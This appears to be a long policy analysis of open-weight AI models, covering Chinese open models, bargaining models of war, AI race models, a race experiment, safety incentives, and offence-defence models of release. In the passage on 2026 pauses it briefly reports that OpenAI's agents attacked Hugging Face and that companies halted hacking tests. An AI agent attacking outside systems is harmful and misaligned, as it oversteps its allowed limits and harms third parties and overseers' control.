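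ChatBIT shows that armies will use open models, but not that China gained a significant advantage from it. By 2026 Chinese companies were publishing the best open models themselves, so an American ban on releases would deny China's army less than it would have in 2024. The larger effect may be on authoritarian governments that can't train good models. They can now use a free one to read and sort their citizens' messages, and no foreign supplier can stop them. Open models protect France from a kill switch for the same reason, and a licence can't limit that protection to chosen countries.

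### From American suppliers to Chinese ones

Countries that replace closed American models with open ones often choose Chinese models. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model at its launch in March 2026, received money from a Japanese government programme. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

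China can't switch these models off, but it can stop supplying new ones. On 8 July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese authorities had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Nine days later President Xi called for open source in his Shanghai speech. Some observers concluded that this settled the matter, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that openness was only the first of four principles in the speech and that the second was to "ensure security and controllability".

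In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank among the world's top ten (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Kimi K3 is above the parameter threshold. The public had until 15 November to comment on the proposal.

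The draft is less severe than the thresholds suggest. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for some open-source exports. Shivam adds that foreigners could still use some Chinese AI services over the internet. If China applied the rules strictly, it would therefore keep selling access to its best models while withholding the weights, as American closed developers do now. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply, but isn't doing so.

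Dependence on Chinese open weights is still milder than dependence on an American service. If China stopped releases tomorrow, Rakuten could keep using its current model for as long as it liked while it looked for another base, such as one from Nvidia or Mistral. It would have months to do this, whereas Anthropic's customers had no notice. But a country that can't train models depends on somebody else's decision to publish, and both superpowers have now shown they are willing to intervene.

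### Does a balance of power keep the peace?

The claim about deterrence is harder to test. The political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995 why rational states fight even though war is wasteful, and his reasoning helps identify when open models might make a difference.

Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each 10. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a war. Any division that gives each more than 40 is better for both than fighting, so a peaceful deal is possible.

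The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about the odds. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each will demand at least 60% of what is in dispute, and they can't both get it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think AI makes such disagreements more likely, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles. Open models help a little, since each government can test the models the other has downloaded. But these tests reveal nothing about the other side's chips, its secret adaptations, or whether it has already broken into the testing government's networks.

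A deal can also fail because power is shifting. Suppose B's chance of winning is 50% today but will be lower next year.

| B's chance of winning next year | What B could get from a deal next year | What B expects from war now |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 to 30 | 40 |
| 30% | 20 to 40 | 40 |
| 45% | 35 to 55 | 40 |

If B's chance of winning will fall to 20%, B does better by fighting now. A could promise to be generous later, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. If B can copy A's models within months, so that B's chance falls only to 45%, B can expect a tolerable deal and has less reason to fight.

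This is the best argument that open models promote peace. It holds only if the leading country publishes its best models or followers catch up quickly, and only if having more chips doesn't decide the outcome. Today the leaders keep their best models closed, and the United States has most of the chips.

By the same arithmetic, spreading a capability can also make war more likely, because it can alarm a country that is ahead even as it reassures one that is falling behind. Suppose that A has an 80% chance of winning a war now and expects to get 70 from it, but free models will raise B's chance from 20% to 50% by next year. A could then get no more than 60 from a deal, so it has a reason to attack before B catches up.

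Rendall and colleagues consider whether anyone would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, which makes an attack extremely dangerous. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a similar gamble would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They also accept that AI could promote peace by easing scarcity and helping to monitor arms control agreements. They argue about what could happen and offer no new data on wars.

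Even an established balance of power can break down. Bostrom draws a comparison with 17th-century Europe, where none of the many independent states could dictate to the rest, yet the Thirty Years' War killed millions of people. Deterrence also requires a target for retaliation, and small groups that download the same weights may not offer one.

Political scientists have tested the idea that equality between states prevents war, with discouraging results. In 1972 Singer, Bremer and Stuckey compared the distribution of military, industrial and demographic strength among the major powers with the amount of war from 1820 to 1965. A more even spread of strength went with less war in the 19th century but more war in the 20th. Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) looked at pairs of states between 1816 and 1965 and found that war was less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger than the other.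 It also found that alliances, democracy and shared borders mattered.

These studies measured armies, steel and population, so they may not apply to software. They also count wars, so a weak state that gives in to a strong one without fighting appears in the data as peace. Supporters of open models want to prevent such submission and could reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of war to do so, but they can't then claim that releasing models openly reliably produces peace.

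There is no direct evidence that open models have prevented or caused a war. Capable open models have been available for less than two years, major wars are rare, and nobody can observe how the same countries would have behaved without the models. The United States and Iran resumed fighting in July 2026, when anyone could download GLM-5.2, but they were far from equal in other respects. A fair test would need rivals whose military strength depended on the models they shared, and no known pair of countries is in that position.

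## How racing between developers affects safety

AI developers that fear falling behind may cut corners on safety. A developer that spends another month testing a model can lose customers, investors and staff to a rival that releases sooner. If a developer skips the tests and its model causes a disaster, it suffers only part of the damage, and its rivals and the public suffer the rest. Each developer therefore has a reason to take more risk than they would all agree to if they decided together.

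### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, such as market leadership. Each can take care or rush. If they work at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one rushes, it wins 90% of the time. Each developer that rushes adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would destroy the prize for both.

| Expected payoff (A, B) | B takes care | B rushes |
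|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 50, 50 | 8, 72 |
| A rushes | 72, 8 | 30, 30 |

If A rushes alone, it expects 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72, which is more than the 50 it would get by taking care. If B is already rushing, A expects 30 by rushing too and only 8 by taking care. Rushing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both rush. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice. Each developer expects 30 instead of 50, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

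With these odds of winning, rushing is worthwhile for a developer unless it adds more than 44 percentage points to the chance of disaster. The table also excludes harm to the public. If a disaster would do the public 1,000 in harm, the expected harm is 400 when both developers rush, and neither developer takes it into account.

The result changes if losing isn't so bad. Suppose the winner gets 60 and the loser 40. A developer that rushes alone expects 0.8 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40) = 46.4, less than the 50 it gets when both take care. If its rival rushes, it expects 33.6 by taking care and 30 by rushing. Both developers therefore take care, although rushing is no more dangerous than before.

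### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) extended this reasoning to any number of teams and to degrees of safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

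The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' precautions don't affect this risk, because only the winner builds the AI. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters in deciding the race, and when it is small, a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

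Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader has a capability of 0.9, the runner-up has 0.6, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.3. The runner-up could match that score only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. It already expects (1 − 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.3 from letting the leader win, so it gains nothing by doing so. In general, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If the lead in this example shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, safety falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 80%.

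Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, reason differently. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens 1/n of the time. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en).

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster | Valid when |
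|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) | μ < en |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] | μ < en − e + 1 |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] | μ < e |

When μ is above these limits, the risk is lower. It is zero if teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] if each team knows only its own. If every team's capability is public, the risk is the expression in the table plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ].

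With e at 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Having more teams in a race usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team rarely wins when five are competing.

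Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. But knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own, as it is in this model when μ is 1. When μ is 4, knowing only one's own is safer, because a leader who knows everyone's capability takes risks whenever any rival is close behind. This matters for open models, since anyone who downloads one can find out how capable its developer is.

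The percentages illustrate how the model works and aren't forecasts. In the model, the race has a single finish line and a disaster is equally bad for every team. Real developers release new AI systems every few months, the lead changes, and nobody knows exactly how much a given precaution improves safety.

### Openness and the option to pause

The model has no variable for openness, but Bostrom used its logic to argue that openness makes a race more dangerous. If everyone has the same algorithms, leads are narrower and more developers are close to the front.

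Racing can make it harder for a developer to pause for safety work. Suppose a developer has a working system but needs another six months to build and test the controls that keep it safe. With a year's lead, it can do this work and still finish first. With a three-month lead, it has to let a rival pass or go ahead without the controls. If many rivals are close behind, at least one will probably be willing to go ahead without them, and it is harder for all of them to agree to wait.

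Bostrom saw the same problem with precautions that make an AI less useful. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, a developer can use it without being overtaken only while no competitor is close behind.

The best open models are roughly three to eight months behind the best closed ones, so a closed developer that paused for six months could lose most or all of its lead over them. Developers that rely on distilling the leader's model would find it harder to overtake, because they would have no newer model to copy during the pause.

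Faster development also leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe only while its systems are less capable than the most capable systems it knows how to control. Safety researchers use existing AI systems to raise that limit. If developers replace their systems twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation, so they will have made less progress by the time systems reach any given level of capability.

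Bostrom still favoured some openness. He thought sharing safety methods was clearly good, since it makes precautions easier for everyone to take. Openness might also let outside researchers notice dangers that a developer would prefer to overlook. He thought publishing algorithms years before the dangerous stage would do little harm, because the information would have spread by then anyway.

### Does openness also shrink the prize?

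Bostrom also argued that openness might make a race safer. If developers expect to share fully in the benefits of AI even if they lose, they have less reason to put speed before safety. In the model, this means a lower e.

The leader's level of care depends on Δ/e, its advantage divided by the enmity between developers. If openness halves that advantage from 0.3 to 0.15, the leader becomes more careful only if enmity falls by more than half.

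| | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed development | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Open, enmity unchanged | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Open, enmity falls by 40% | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Open, enmity falls by 70% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0% |

Openness improves safety only if it reduces enmity (how much developers mind losing) by a larger proportion than it reduces the front-runner's lead. Researchers have estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones, but nobody has measured how much openness reduces enmity.

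*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) analyses a way to reduce the prize for winning without reducing the leader's advantage. In a Windfall Clause, developers promise to donate a share τ of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. This multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where d measures how much developers dislike the donation compared with a disaster. If τ is 0.5 and d is 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 falls to about 0.28, and a leader with an advantage of 0.3 takes full precautions. If τ is 0.2, the same leader's safety level rises only from 0.6 to 0.72.

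Releasing weights for free probably shrinks the prize for winning the race less reliably than such a contract, because the developer may still profit from chips, cloud services or its next model. As Bostrom pointed out, rivals also can't be sure they will share the benefits if the developer is free to stop publishing later. Meta and Alibaba have each withheld the weights of a new flagship model.

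### How large could the effect be?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify racing by modelling the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A company that goes more slowly has more time to learn about safety before its models become more dangerous.

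Labs have two reasons to develop AI too fast. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the market against any one rival by 2.5. When three labs compete, each also takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.

Gan combines these reasons into a "hurdle", the amount by which another month of delay must reduce the total danger before a lab accepts it:

hurdle for a racing lab = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

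N is the number of labs, and r is their monthly discount rate on future income (0.25%). κ measures how much a month's head start helps (7.5%), and π is the share of the labs' total stakes that goes to the winner (0.5). With three labs, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. If a common rule set the same pace for every lab, the hurdle would be only r, or 0.25%, because no lab could gain on another.

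| Scenario | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would go at exactly that speed. The model therefore shows how much a common rule would help if these assumptions were right, not whether real labs are racing this hard or how dangerous AI is. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4%, which is a smaller but still large benefit.

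The common rule in the table is also extreme, because labs would spend 0.06% of their computing on capability research, compared with 50% when they race. A rule that delayed the end of the period by at most a year would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, labs would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. No lab could get ahead, so none would gain by moving faster, and each would have to consider all the danger its research added to the shared frontier.

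The apparent contradiction with the formula Δ/e, in which a lead of zero means no safety at all, comes from different assumptions about what a lab gains by rushing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, level teams can still win by skipping precautions, whereas in Gan's, a lab that rushes moves everyone forward together. The disagreement about openness therefore depends largely on how long a developer that rushes can keep its advantage. Openness removes the reason to race if rivals get everything at once. If they get it late or in part, openness can bring them close behind while still rewarding whoever gets ahead.

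Open development in 2026 is much nearer to the second case. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights only 11 days after launching the model, but weights don't reveal everything a developer learned while training them. The leading American labs publish neither the weights nor the methods of their best models. Gan accepts that delays, private research and foreign rivals would all weaken his result.

### What people did in a simulated race

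These models assume that developers work out their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to play a company developing a technology. The game is related to the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which careful developers pay more and move more slowly, while reckless ones risk a setback.

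In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately:

| Payment for the round | Opponent chose Safe | Opponent chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chose Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and tied players split the prize. But players who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings. The chance of a setback was the proportion of their moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

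The prize gave players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. If both choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and each earns 50 + 9 = 59. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and earns 110.4 in total. Even in the 90% group, the chance of losing these earnings is only 10%, so the expected payoff is about 99.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitudes to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People in the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe about equally often.

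The researchers added the 10% group later, and their report gives conflicting results for it. According to one caption, people in this group chose Unsafe less often than those facing higher risks, but the regression estimates and the discussion indicate that they chose it more often.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. In their main regressions, which covered 2,888 choices by 338 participants, players who had just chosen Safe had almost twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The effect was weaker in the type of analysis they had registered in advance, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

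The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were higher for each step they were behind. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis excluded opening moves (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

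The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. Every participant also had a rival and the same prize, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself made people less careful. Setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas real developers can also harm people outside the race. The experiment doesn't show whether the risk of harming others would make developers more careful.

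### When customers pay for safety

Competition can also improve safety if customers notice the difference. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra training to make such mistakes rarer.

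The agency's preferred amount of safety training is:

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here b is how much accidents cost an agency that has done little training, A is how strongly its profit depends on its costs, λ is the price of each training example, and β describes how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases. If β is 1, the formula becomes the square root of bA/λ, so an agency that faces four times the cost from accidents will want twice as much training.

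Tsoy finds that competing agencies spend more on safety than they would if they maximised their combined profits, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes some of its rivals' customers. In the race models, competition reduces safety because precautions slow a developer down and a disaster hurts everyone, whereas each agency in Tsoy's market pays for its own accidents. More competitors can still reduce safety spending in that market, because each agency earns less.

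The provider may spend too little on safety training because the training makes every agency's chatbot safer, but the provider receives only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. The agencies might all be better off if they jointly paid for more training, but they negotiate separately.

Tsoy leaves the study of open models to future research, but his formulas suggest that agencies using them might have to do all the safety training themselves. In his model, a provider's only reward for safety is a higher fee, and a developer that gives its model away and earns nothing from its users collects no fee. Suppose five agencies each want 100 units of safety training. If the provider supplies the equivalent of 60, each agency adds 40. If it supplies none, each agency does all 100. The chatbots are equally safe in both cases, but in the second, all five agencies repeat the 60 units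 that the provider could have done once.

Some businesses already take this responsibility. DoorDash, for example, pays for its own precautions when it uses Chinese open models. A business without safety expertise may take fewer precautions than Tsoy's formula suggests, or buy from a developer that handles safety for it. An open developer that earns money by hosting its own model, as Alibaba does, also has some reason to make it safe for customers.

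Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and his result doesn't extend to them. A travel agency pays to stop its chatbot from misleading customers because it would otherwise lose their business. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to attack a hospital.

### The pledges and pauses of 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed this policy so that it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead.

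Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work later that year. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported, and then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

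These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition makes any delay impossible. But they came after the companies' own systems had caused or nearly caused harm, which exposed the companies to investigations and angry customers. The companies therefore had a private reason to act, as in Tsoy's market. The August pauses also lasted only weeks. We can't tell from them whether a developer would wait six months, as in Bostrom's example, because of a danger that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

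Many people in the industry doubt that companies will do this alone, and AI employees asked the American government to help in their July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Gan's model shows why they might want help. If one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule and the other two are free to respond, those two reduce their research from 50% of computing to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, just over a quarter of the improvement from a rule for all three.

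In late September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan expects the race to continue. In his model, even if every lab raised the share of its computing devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, because labs would feel safer and race faster.

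Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed, so they would be racing even if nobody released open weights. Open developers can make the race closer, especially if they come near enough to the frontier to win customers from the leaders. In Gan's main scenario, removing a fourth competitor would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 81% to 75%, while a common rule for the remaining three would reduce it to 6%.

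## Whether open release helps defenders more than attackers

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't control what people do with the model. A hospital can use it to find and fix flaws in its software, but a criminal can use it to find the same flaws and break in. The offence-defence balance compares the harm attackers can do using a capability to the protection defenders can get from it. This balance varies by field, so evidence about hacking can't show whether open release helps defenders more than attackers in biology.

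### What a developer gives up

A closed developer can monitor its users, ban some of them, strengthen its safeguards after a failure, or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy and run it without monitoring.

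In exchange, outsiders can examine the model for flaws and retrain it to correct them, without the developer's permission. But a repaired version doesn't replace the copies people already have. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that modified versions often go through less rigorous tests than the originals.

Because nobody can undo a release, waiting can be worthwhile even when the release would probably do good. Suppose publishing a model has a 90% chance of bringing society 10 units of benefit and a 10% chance of doing 50 units of harm. Publishing it now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If a year of closed use would reveal which case is true, and the delay would reduce the benefit to 8, waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, because the developer can keep a dangerous model closed. The advantage disappears if a rival publishes an equivalent model in the meantime,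 or if closed use doesn't reveal the danger.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the additional risk it creates beyond what people could already do with other available tools. If a new model writes convincing fraudulent emails but ten older open models do so equally well, its marginal risk from email fraud is small, even if such fraud is common.

OpenAI applied a test of this kind in 2025. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe how the company trained its open model gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks before deciding whether to publish it. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss wasn't "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. They object that this standard shifts as new models are released and that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without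 presenting comparable tests.

Small marginal risks can compound. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 10% over the previous one, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high as it began.

### Who would get the model anyway

A foreign intelligence agency might steal a closed model, distil it or build its own, while a small hospital can do none of these. Commey (2026) models this difference mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. In Commey's model, if a developer withholds its weights, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute after a random delay. A group that finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year waits 1/λ years on average.

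Commey measures a group's access as the number of years it will have a substitute, giving less weight to years further in the future:

A = λ/[ρ(λ + ρ)]

The discount rate, ρ, sets how quickly the weight falls over time. If ρ is 0.1, permanent access from today counts as 1/0.1 = 10 discounted years. Commey's baseline values of λ are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders.

| | Average wait for a substitute | Access if the developer withholds | Access if it publishes | Access lost by withholding |
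|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 9.05 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 8.75 | 10 | 1.25 |

Withholding reduces defenders' access more than sophisticated adversaries' access, so it leaves those adversaries with an advantage. Commey's own discount rate of 0.35 gives smaller totals (2.09 and 1.90) but the same ranking. However, the values of λ are assumptions, and withholding would favour defenders if they found substitutes faster than adversaries did.

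This calculation leaves out opportunists, who would misuse a free model but lack the skill or money to find a substitute for a withheld one. Release makes the biggest difference to them. The chance that a group still has no substitute after one year is e^(−λ), which is 39% for sophisticated adversaries, 50% for defenders and nearly 100% for opportunists. The next table combines these chances with invented values for the good or harm that each group would do.

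| | Chance that the group would otherwise lack access | Value of its access | Expected effect of release | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 50% | +100 | +50 | +50 |
| Sophisticated adversaries | 39% | −100 | −39 | +11 |
| Opportunists | 100% | −8 | −8 | +3 |
| Irreversible loss | – | – | −10 | −7 |

Open release does more good than harm unless the table includes irreversible loss, such as the expected harm from a disaster that a recall would have prevented. Even without that loss, release would do more harm than good if the harm done by opportunists rose from 8 to more than 11.

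Commey compares four policies: keeping the model closed, giving selected defenders early access before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with almost none. With the baseline values, early access scores −1.07 on Commey's welfare scale, narrowly ahead of publishing with safeguards at −1.11. Keeping the model closed scores −1.46, and publishing it with almost no safeguards scores −1.96.

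Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access in 31%, keeping the model closed in 18%, and publishing with almost no safeguards in 7%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they aren't the chances that each policy is right. With wider ranges, keeping the model closed was best in 32% of cases, almost level with publishing with safeguards.

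The harm done by opportunists had a large effect on how often keeping the model closed was best. This rose from 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse to 38% of those with the most. Nobody has measured how many opportunists a public release would enable, or how much harm they would do.

### Why equal access can favour attackers

An attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and wait for people to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this race as a game played in weekly rounds, in which better AI makes each side's attempts more likely to succeed.

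If a step succeeds with probability κ in each round, it takes 1/κ rounds on average. Adding up the steps with Landolt and colleagues' values gives the average time each side needs when both use the same model:

| Model that both sides use | Attack ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 rounds | 35 rounds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 rounds | 13 rounds |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 rounds | 10 rounds |

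Better AI speeds up both sides, but the attacker goes from slightly slower than the defender to faster. After a patch ships, it takes another nine weeks to reach everyone, and better AI doesn't shorten that wait. When Landolt and colleagues solve their full game-theoretic model, replacing GPT-4o with Mythos Preview on both sides raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changes defenders' welfare.

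If defenders get early access to Mythos Preview while attackers still have Opus 4.6, the patch now comes first, shipping after about 10 rounds, while the attack is ready after about 12. The best head start in the game, 24 rounds or 168 days, reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. When Landolt and colleagues varied the chances of success, early access remained the best policy in 80% to 95% of their simulations.

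The exact figures deserve little weight, because Landolt and colleagues got them by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the chances of success from benchmark results. But the idea has a precedent. Anthropic gave Mozilla early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release.

In this game, "public release" means that both sides can use the model, whether or not its weights are public. The result is therefore about when each side gets access, and a developer could give defenders a head start before either an open-weight or a closed-weight release.

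Landolt and colleagues also assume that attackers can't get an equivalent model during the head start. Commey allows for this. If μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place and τ is the length of the head start in years, the chance that they finish in time is:

μ/(μ + λ) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

With Commey's baseline values for defender speed (μ = 2.5) and adversary speed (λ = 0.95), a six-month head start succeeds 60% of the time. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries are quick (λ = 4), even a full year succeeds only 11% of the time. Early access also has to reach the right people. Firefox users benefited because Anthropic included Mozilla, but a small company that writes hospital software may never be invited.

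### When one person's mistake is enough

Publishing weights increases the number of people whose judgement everyone else has to rely on. If 100 people hold a dangerous capability and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the total at 1%, each person's chance would have to be about 0.01%. This calculation is valid only if the risks are independent, and it isn't an estimate of how dangerous any existing model is.

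The problem arises even when every developer means well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called it the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the member who most overestimates the benefit of acting decides for everyone. Suppose five developers have similar models, any of which would do more harm than good if published. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

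If publishing required three of the five to agree, the chance of a harmful release would fall to 0.9%. But the rule could also block a useful release that most of the group misjudged. Developers who read the same research tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote would be less reliable than this calculation implies.

In 2019 Bostrom proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, which extends this concern to technology in general. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His example was a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from ordinary materials, which a few people would use even if everyone else opposed it.

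Competition offers no protection against what Nick Bostrom calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thought that surviving one would require extremely effective policing and global cooperation, and recognised that the surveillance involved would be dangerous too. People who value open models for the freedom they give have good reason to dislike this remedy. The hypothesis that such technologies are possible may also be false, and nobody knows whether AI will lead to one. In most uses of AI, one person's mistake doesn't ruin everyone else.

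### Hacking

AISI estimates that open models trail the closed frontier in hacking by four to seven months, based on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The lag was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

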